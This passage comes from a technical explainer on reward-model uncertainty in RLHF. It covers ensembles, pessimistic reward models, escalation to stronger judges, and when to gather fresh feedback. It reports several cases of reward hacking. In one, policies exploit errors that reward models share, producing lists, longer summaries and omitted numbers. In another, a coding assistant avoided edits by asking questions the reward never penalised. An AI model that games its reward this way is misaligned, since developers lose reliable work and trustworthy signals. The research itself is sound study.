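The pessimistic method's clearest gain was on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N sampling gave worse answers than a single draw. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best β for each case but used a fixed, very large N for best-of-N.

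They suggest that the gap is often small because answers to these questions are either right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger gap where quality comes in degrees, as when a judge grades the whole proof rather than just the final answer, but they leave testing this to later work.

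## Can disagreement among reward models serve as a confidence bound?

KL and chi-squared penalties keep a policy close to the data only if the reference model generated the logged responses. An ensemble of reward models avoids this limitation. The developer trains several reward models on the same human feedback, scores each new response with all of them, and lowers the score when they disagree. This requires no propensities, but it protects against reward errors only if the models disagree wherever they are wrong.

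### Training and combining an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, start from one pretrained language model, give it an output layer that produces a single score, and fine-tune five copies on the same comparisons. The copies differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the new layer and the order of the training data. If R₁, …, R_k are the models' scores for a response, there are three common ways to combine them:

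mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

variance rule: mean − λ · variance of R₁, …, R_k

One model that greatly overrates a response can still raise its mean score, so the mean isn't cautious. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. In the variance rule, λ sets how much disagreement lowers the score.

The reward models' scores must first be comparable. Preferences identify only differences in reward, so two equally good models may differ by a constant on every response to a prompt. If one of five models scores every response 3 points below the others, the minimum is always that model's score and the other four have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

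### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of simulation as the 2022 work on overoptimisation, with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled which response was better in pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Their main tests used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters.

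In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all reached final gold scores about 30 per cent higher than the average single reward model, and up to about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. The mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance rule never did.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance rule reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably lower performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With noisy labels, training against the mean made the variance among the models about 2.5 times as large, while training against the variance rule raised it by only 20 per cent. This suggests that the policy trained against the mean was exploiting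 responses that only some of the models overrated, an error that an ensemble can detect.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and looked for errors that an ensemble can't catch. They pretrained a language model five times and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out summaries, the 25 models of the largest size had a mean accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two models with different pretraining chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

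Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in their pretraining or only in their fine-tuning. When the largest models' scores were averaged, best-of-n summaries beat the original policy's 90 per cent of the time for ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3 per cent for those with different fine-tuning, and 85.3 per cent for single models. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the other ways of combining scores, and taking the mean was usually the best or close to it. Different pretraining therefore seems to have helped more than combining the scores cautiously.

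Some errors survived even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. In the human preference data, about 8 per cent of responses contained a list, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses contained one. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum of their scores would not have prevented them.

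Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The simulation by Coste and colleagues could have missed some of these errors because it measured quality only with another reward model, the gold model. If the gold model also gave long answers higher scores, for example, an ensemble that encouraged them would have looked successful.

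### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. Suppose each of J models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of their mean then has a variance of σ²/J_eff, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. This may be one reason why Coste and colleagues gained little from a fifth model. If the models have no separate offsets, their expected disagreement, measured as the variance among their scores, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. As the correlation rises, the ensemble therefore becomes less accurate while its members agree more.

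Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose five models all score a response 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9 or 0.4, and no method of combining the scores can tell which, because they are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that distinguishing the two cases requires either an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. An outside measure has errors too, and its random noise can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two measures with independent errors, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer and a separate judge, solve this problem.

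They also bound the harm from searching. If the learner picks the highest mean score among K responses, the expected overestimate is at most

√(2v · log K)

apart from any constant offset, where v limits the spread of the mean's error. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit for 1,000 responses is 0.33 with five independent models and 0.58 with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding any number of models with the same correlation lowers it only to 0.53. But v includes the shared error, so a developer can't calculate this limit from the models' scores alone.

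Disagreement may not reliably track distance from the data either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used DPO with three penalty strengths to train three versions of a policy, then optimised each version against three reward models. The most cautious version's responses were closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them most, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.80 for the least cautious. This is weak evidence, since three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six.

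### One formula for the three rules

The three rules look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one formula. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score equal weight. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

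r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free and r̃ approaches the minimum. In between,

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + further terms

and the further terms vanish if p is a normal distribution. That leaves the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.

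| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.1 · log(0.8 · e⁻¹⁰ + 0.2), or 0.16. The variance rule gives 0.8 − 0.178/0.2, or −0.09, which is below every model's score. It treats the scores as normally distributed and so penalises the response for very low rewards that none of the models predicted. (The figure of 0.178 divides the squared deviations by nine. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models, which would give a result of exactly 0.)

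Training with a KL penalty multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β), before rescaling. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 for each of the eight models and 1 for the other two. The mean rule gives a factor of about 3,000, while the exact formula gives 5, the harmonic mean of the ten factors, so the two low-scoring models remove most of the increase. The exact formula never exceeds the minimum by more than β log k, which is 0.23 here, so at small β it behaves much like the minimum rule, which did poorly for Eisenstein and colleagues.

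Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few scores. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five models. Their advice is reasonable when the scores are spread fairly evenly around the mean, but the example shows how it can fail when a minority of models give much lower scores than the rest.

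Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, mainly for simplicity. With a KL penalty of 0.01, λ would then be 50. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 when they tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning, including in runs with that same penalty. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for poor calibration, but a 500-fold difference is a lot for poor calibration to explain. It may be better to choose β and the KL penalty separately, which their framework allows.

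The paper contains no experiments, and its theoretical argument requires calibration, meaning that the spread of p must reflect how wrong the scores are likely to be. If all ten models wrongly give a response a score of 1, the formula returns 1 for every β. A Bayesian version of the argument reverses both minus signs, so uncertainty *raises* the reward, to 0.98 in the example. The mathematics therefore doesn't justify choosing the pessimistic version, and the reason to choose it is to prevent overoptimisation.

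### Estimating uncertainty with one model

Ensembles are expensive. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even ensembles of small adapters take extra memory and computation, and argues for an estimate that a developer can add to an existing reward model. One such method is a Bayesian last layer. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features z, the reward is a weighted sum θᵀz, and the developer estimates how uncertain the weights θ are. In the version set out in *RewardUQ* (2026), the uncertainty of a response's reward is

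u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the logged comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ here sets the strength of the prior. The weight w reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

The uncertainty in this formula depends directly on coverage. When λ = 1 and a feature varies independently of the others, its weight starts with an uncertainty of 1 and stays there if the feature never differed between two logged responses. After four evenly matched comparisons in which the feature differed by 1, the uncertainty falls to 0.71, and after 100 it falls to 0.20. The penalty for linear models in sequential decisions works the same way. But like any measure based on features, it can show good coverage merely because the features are coarse.

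*RewardUQ* compared this Bayesian layer with ensembles of output layers, ensembles of adapters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varying scores. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of output layers beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. For methods that leave the language model unchanged, starting from a model already trained to score responses helped considerably. For the two models examined in detail, the predicted bounds on preference probabilities were well calibrated on RewardBench, a standard test set. The study didn't test the bounds on responses from a policy optimised against the reward model, where overoptimisation occurs.

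A Bayesian estimate can also cover more of the network. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies one to an adapter's weights and uses it in best-of-n sampling. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), this method reduces overoptimisation.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can also build the caution into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model with a method called PET, which minimises

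[score of its own best-of-n choices − score of a reference policy's responses] + β · (prediction error on the logged preferences)

Each training step takes the response that the current reward model scores highest among 64 and lowers its score relative to the reference. The second term stops the model from lowering scores that the logged preferences support. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* uses a similar adversarial reward model but keeps a KL penalty, which PET leaves out.

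Xu, Kang and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones.

| Reward model used for reinforcement learning | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimistic training prevented a collapse when there was no KL penalty, but its best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with its usual penalty. The gain was clearer for film reviews, where an automatic sentiment score served as the true reward. PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary method and 95.0 for DPO.

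PET's single-policy guarantee says that, with high probability, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model does nearly as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward model, provided the log covers the resulting policy. This guarantee doesn't extend to the policies in the right-hand column. The KL divergence of best-of-64 sampling from the model that generates the samples is at most about 3.2, while the successful policy had a divergence of 114 from the reference model. The theorem doesn't explain that policy's good performance, though the result is encouraging evidence.

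### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also determine which responses a stronger model should judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a model to compare two responses and estimate how far the pair was from the training data. Because the model scores the pair directly, it avoids the arbitrary constants that complicate ensembles. When the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons before it answers.

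On RewardBench, the small model ranked 87.3 per cent of pairs correctly. Sending the most uncertain 42.5 per cent to the judge raised this to 91.6 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for the same number chosen at random and 92.3 per cent if the judge decided every pair. On RM-Bench, a harder test, sending the most uncertain 44.1 per cent raised accuracy from 68.0 to 81.9 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent for random selection. The benefit for a trained policy was smaller. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rose from 28.1 to 29.8 per cent when the judge handled about 18 per cent of pairs during training, compared with 28.5 per cent for random selection.

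Using an uncertainty estimate to choose which cases to send to a judge is less demanding than using it as a confidence bound, since the estimate only has to rank cases. If the estimate is too high, the judge reviews a case unnecessarily. The danger is a confident mistake, because it is never sent to the judge. The judge may also be wrong without signalling any uncertainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that an AI judge must recognise what it doesn't know in order to seek further guidance, and that judges built from general-purpose language models don't automatically have this ability.

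### Comparison with a lower confidence bound

The margin in a lower confidence bound is justified by a proof. The table compares such a bound with other ways to produce a cautious score.

| | Lower confidence bound | Ensemble | Bayesian last layer | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is random? | The logged feedback | Usually only the training seed | The last layer's weights, given the log | The logged feedback |
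| Does coverage enter? | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes, for the model's features | Yes, through the fit to the log |
| Does the error bound hold for all policies at once? | Yes, for all the candidates | There is no such bound | Only with a suitably wide margin and the right features | The guarantee covers only best-of-n policies |
| Has anyone checked it off the training distribution? | The proof covers this, if its assumptions hold | Yes, and shared errors appeared | On a test set, but *RewardUQ* did not test optimised policies | Only through the quality of the trained policies |

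The first difference matters most for reply C, which users accepted all four times in the log. If five simple models each estimate a separate acceptance rate for every reply and train on the same log, all five estimates for C are 1.00. Resampling the records for each model hardly helps, because a resampled log includes C at least once 98 per cent of the time, and every use of C in it is a success. All five estimates are therefore still 1.00 about 91 per cent of the time, and all three combination rules then choose C. The lower confidence bound for C was only 0.32, because it allows for users who might have reacted differently.

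Neural networks may disagree more about C because they start from different random values, but disagreement from this source is little evidence of the number of records. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers on top of one language model using the same data, and they still disagreed. Each layer has about 2,000 parameters, so it is probably a weighted sum of the same features. Such a model typically has a single best fit to a dataset, so some of the disagreement may arise only because training stopped before reaching that fit.

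PEPO, which takes the minimum over policies trained on separate parts of the log, is closer to a real bound. In its theoretical version, Barla and colleagues measure each policy's implied reward relative to its average on the other parts, which removes arbitrary constants. But training on separate data would not be enough for C, because C has only successes in every part that contains it. The guarantee also needs the adjustment for how often people compared each pair of responses.

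Searching over many responses creates another gap. Suppose five models independently overrate a certain kind of bad response one time in ten. All five overrate the same response only once in 100,000 times, but a search through 12,500 such responses will find one that all five overrate for about 12 per cent of prompts. A lower confidence bound accounts for the search by widening its margins as the number of candidates grows, while the ensemble rules apply the same λ or the same minimum however many responses the learner tries.

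Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. evaluated policies after optimisation, when a bound is most likely to fail. But they measured the policies' quality, which shows whether the caution helped, but not how often a response was worse than its lowered score. To find that out, a developer would have to collect human judgements of the optimised policy's responses and compare them with the lowered scores.

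## When should new feedback be collected instead?

Human judgements of a new policy's own responses can both test a bound and fill gaps in the log that caution cannot fill. In the three-reply example, the learner that compared lower bounds chose A, although users accept B more often. Once the new assistant always uses A, the log gains records only of A. A's lower bound climbs towards 0.70 while B's stays at 0.611, so the learner never switches.

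Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study learners that start with a log and then keep acting. They construct a problem in which the best action has the fewest records and every other action has a fixed reward. If a learner that follows the lower bound doesn't choose the best action first, it never tries that action. Its expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

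### What caution costs

Over 100,000 requests, always using A instead of B loses 5,000 acceptances. Collecting more feedback on B and C would lose far fewer. If users accept C at its true rate, about 31 more uses would bring the upper bound of its 95 per cent interval below 0.70, with about nine more corrections than A would have caused. B would need about 640 more uses to raise its lower bound above 0.70, and users would on average accept B more often than A during those uses.

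The developer doesn't know the true rates in advance, but can still make a rough comparison. Trying a reply is worthwhile on average if

chance that it is better × gain per request × number of future requests > expected cost of the trial

Suppose an untested reply has a 1 in 20 chance of saving 0.05 corrections per request, and testing it would cause nine extra corrections. The trial is expected to save more corrections than it causes if the assistant will handle more than 3,600 further requests of this kind.

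This sum treats all corrections alike, but the people who receive bad replies during the trial may not be the ones who benefit later. Caution also affects users unevenly. If a group makes 2 per cent of the requests, the log of 1,000 requests contains only about two uses of B for that group. A cautious learner might improve the service for everyone else but keep giving this group the old replies, even if those replies suit them badly.

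### Fresh responses without fresh judgements

Preference fine-tuning can use new responses without collecting human feedback on them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with reinforcement learning that samples responses from the current policy and scores them with a reward model fitted to the same logged pairs. The paper proves that DPO needs a strict form of all-policy coverage, with a limit on every importance weight. Reinforcement learning needs that limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, provided the reward model's scores are bounded.

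Suppose people compared only two responses, β is 0.1, and DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.01. The difference between the rewards is still correct, so the loss doesn't change. But both probabilities are now about 10 per cent too low, and the missing probability can go to a third response that nobody compared. A learner that samples from its own policy will encounter the third response, and the KL penalty will discourage that response.

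Song and colleagues added a KL penalty, measured on fresh samples, to DPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the TL;DR summaries, this raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The method conveniently needed no new labels, but if the reward model overrates a reply, sampling that reply more often won't reveal the mistake.

### Judging the current policy's responses

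*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that collects feedback on the current policy's own responses. In each round, the policy writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the better of each pair, and DPO trains the next policy on those choices. As the policy improves, it writes more responses like those of the target policy, so the next round of feedback is more informative.

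Let C be the worst coverage of the target policy by any policy within distance R of it, measured on features of the text, and let ε be the error that the developer will accept. Ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons required is

fixed log: C / ε²

fresh feedback: the larger of R² / ε² and C · log(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives 100,000 comparisons for the fixed log and about 3,900 for fresh feedback. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards depend linearly on known features, and that each round contains at least about C comparisons. Fresh feedback therefore still requires some initial coverage, and a policy that never writes reply D will get no feedback on it in any round.

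Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, a corollary suggests collecting more feedback in the first and last rounds than in the rounds between them. The first round should be large because coverage is still poor, and the last because the remaining errors are small and hard to measure.

In an experiment on TL;DR, a policy with 1.4 billion parameters kept improving over five rounds of fresh feedback, while one trained repeatedly with DPO on the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then got worse. But the policy with fresh feedback received five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better coverage from that of more data. In a second experiment with an 8-billion-parameter chat model, length-corrected win rates were 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent after successive rounds of fresh feedback, compared with 41.3 per cent after three passes of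 DPO without it. Reward models supplied the labels in both experiments, so if their scores didn't match what people want, more rounds would only have trained the policy to fit those errors.

Choosing which responses to compare can save more labels. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, direct comparisons towards the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Learning which of two bad replies is worse, for example, helps little. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons and use an estimate of reward uncertainty to select the responses. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of 200,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses. They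 extrapolate to a thousandfold saving with a million comparisons. However, a larger reward model both simulated the human choices and judged the final policies, and real people would be less consistent.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, offers some evidence from live users of a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The training method requires feedback on the current policy, so Cursor, the company behind the tool, releases a new version to users and collects their reactions within two hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and making no suggestion earns 0, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative,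 the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent, so the main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions.

Collecting new feedback doesn't fix a badly designed reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's coding assistant learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. The log covered the current policy almost perfectly, so poor coverage wasn't the cause. The team noticed that the assistant was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

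### Randomising with restraint

Developers of language models can have paid raters judge responses before any user relies on them, whereas doctors can't judge a treatment's effect without giving it to someone. After raters rule out obviously unacceptable responses, the developer can show real users a random choice from the rest and record the probability of showing each one.

How the developer randomises affects both the risk and the information gained. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) shows that mixing the existing policy with random choices is safe but gains less information than it could. It proposes water-filling, a general technique for sharing out a limited amount by raising the lowest levels first. The table applies that idea to the three replies. The second and third plans each keep 90 per cent of every reply's old probability and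 redistribute the rest.

| Plan | A | B | C | Acceptance rate during collection | Largest weight for always using one of these replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 90% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 70.4% | 250 |
| Spread the spare 10% evenly | 84.3% | 12.0% | 3.7% | 69.5% | 27 |
| Give the spare 10% to the rarest replies | 81% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 67.6% | 10.5 |
| Rule out C, split evenly between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 72.5% | 2 (A or B only) |

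The third plan covers all three replies best, but it shows C to nearly one user in ten. If raters have good grounds to reject C, the last plan is better. After A and B had each been used 1,000 times, B would have the higher acceptance rate about 99 per cent of the time, and collecting the data would improve the service. But if the raters wrongly reject a good reply, this plan will never correct the mistake.

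### Asking for help near failures

A robot that asks for help needs a way to tell when it is uncertain. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), the robot keeps an interval around each action it predicts. When it sees an expert's action fall outside the interval, it widens later intervals, and otherwise it narrows them slightly. The update for the interval's width q is

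new q = q + (γ / p) · (miss − α)

where γ is the step size, miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside and 0 if not, and α is the target miss rate. The update happens only when the robot sees the expert's action, and p is the probability of that. Dividing by p makes up for the steps without feedback, much as inverse-propensity weighting makes up for rarely logged actions. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes wide.

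In a simulation, the expert changed where the robot should put a cup. Under the new method, the expert's share of the steps then rose from about 20 to 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent under a method that relied mainly on disagreement within an ensemble. The ensemble's members had all learned the old goal, so they were unlikely to disagree. The new method detected the change because the expert was already giving unrequested feedback on a fifth of the steps.

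*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) collects new feedback when a robot shows signs of failing. The system compares the camera images and the robot's planned movements with records of successful attempts. If the plan lacks support in those records on two checks in a row, a person takes control until the robot's plans again resemble successful ones. The robot then trains on the person's corrections from attempts that succeeded.

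The table gives averages over seven tasks with a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. Each success rate comes from 25 attempts per task.

| Training data | Success rate | Extra time at the controls per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 full demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds of corrections, with a person deciding when to take over | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
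| Two rounds of corrections, with automatic requests | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Corrections made better use of human time than full demonstrations, which largely repeat steps the robot can already do. This comparison counts only the time a person spent controlling the robot, not any time spent waiting for it to need help. The method also lets the robot get close to failure, which is acceptable when it is handling towels but may not be when it is near patients or in traffic.

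### Optimism for collection, pessimism for launch

An optimistic learner takes the action with the highest *upper* confidence bound. In the three-reply example, it starts with C. If users react at C's true rate, C's upper bound falls below B's after about 13 more uses, and the learner switches to B. By then it has caused about four more corrections than A would have. Optimism works here because the learner sees the result of each choice. Trying an overrated action corrects the estimate, but an underrated action may stay underrated because the learner may never try it. With a fixed log, nothing corrects an overestimate before launch, so the optimistic learner would give C to everyone.

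The right balance between pessimism and optimism depends on how long the learner will keep acting and learning. Sentenac and colleagues show that pessimism has better guarantees when that period is short compared with the log and the log covers actions unevenly, while optimism does better when the period is long or the coverage is even.

The paper's own algorithm uses a budget to switch between the pessimistic and optimistic rules. Each cautious choice adds to the budget, and each exploratory choice uses some of it if the action's lower bound is below a safe benchmark. The algorithm explores only while the budget is positive, and a parameter α sets how much it may use. At α = 0 the algorithm is purely pessimistic, and at large values it is mostly optimistic. With α = 0.5 and 1,000 planned requests, about eight uses of A add enough budget for the first use of C, while one use of A adds enough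 for nearly five uses of B. If the developer knows how long the assistant will run, the algorithm can also use future additions to the budget early. The guarantee is loose for such a small log, since it allows the assistant to fall 34 percentage points below the old one.

Human takeovers can show an optimistic learner where to explore. *Q-OIL* gives a bonus for the actions people take during a takeover, so the robot treats those actions as worth trying, and the task's own reward then determines whether they were good. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer. In one test, a robot trained with the bonus put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a similar method without a bonus never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans, the success rates were 70 and 30 per cent, though each method had only ten attempts.

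### Randomised trials and their limits

Doctors can collect new evidence with a randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance. In the earlier hospital example, doctors already treated half of the ordinary patients, so a trial of the same size would estimate the drug's effect on them about as precisely as the records do. But hidden reasons for the doctors' choices could not bias the trial's estimate. Few doctors would agree to assign the drug at random to frail patients whom they expect it to harm, so the trial would leave out the same patients as trimming does.

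An algorithm can also learn during a trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Its algorithm builds on Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one on current data, so exploration declines as evidence accumulates. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the researchers first ran a pilot with 10 people. In the main trial, the algorithm decided each day which prompts to send to each of 70 participants, for 70 days per person, and the team developed an automatic system to monitor it. This is a good setting for exploration because an unhelpful message about brushing does little harm.

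### When collection is ruled out

Some harms are too serious to measure by trial and error. If *n* uses of a reply cause no harm, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of harm is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 harmless uses. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the trial would probably harm someone within its first 1,000 uses.

New feedback is also of little use if people can't recognise the harm, as with a wrong medical dose, or if the outcome won't appear until years after the decision. Sometimes nobody can collect new feedback because the service has closed or the developer has lost access to its users. Expert review or simulation may provide some of the missing information without exposing anyone to harm. Where neither is informative enough, the developer has only the old log and should leave a barely tried action unused,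 even though it may be the best one.
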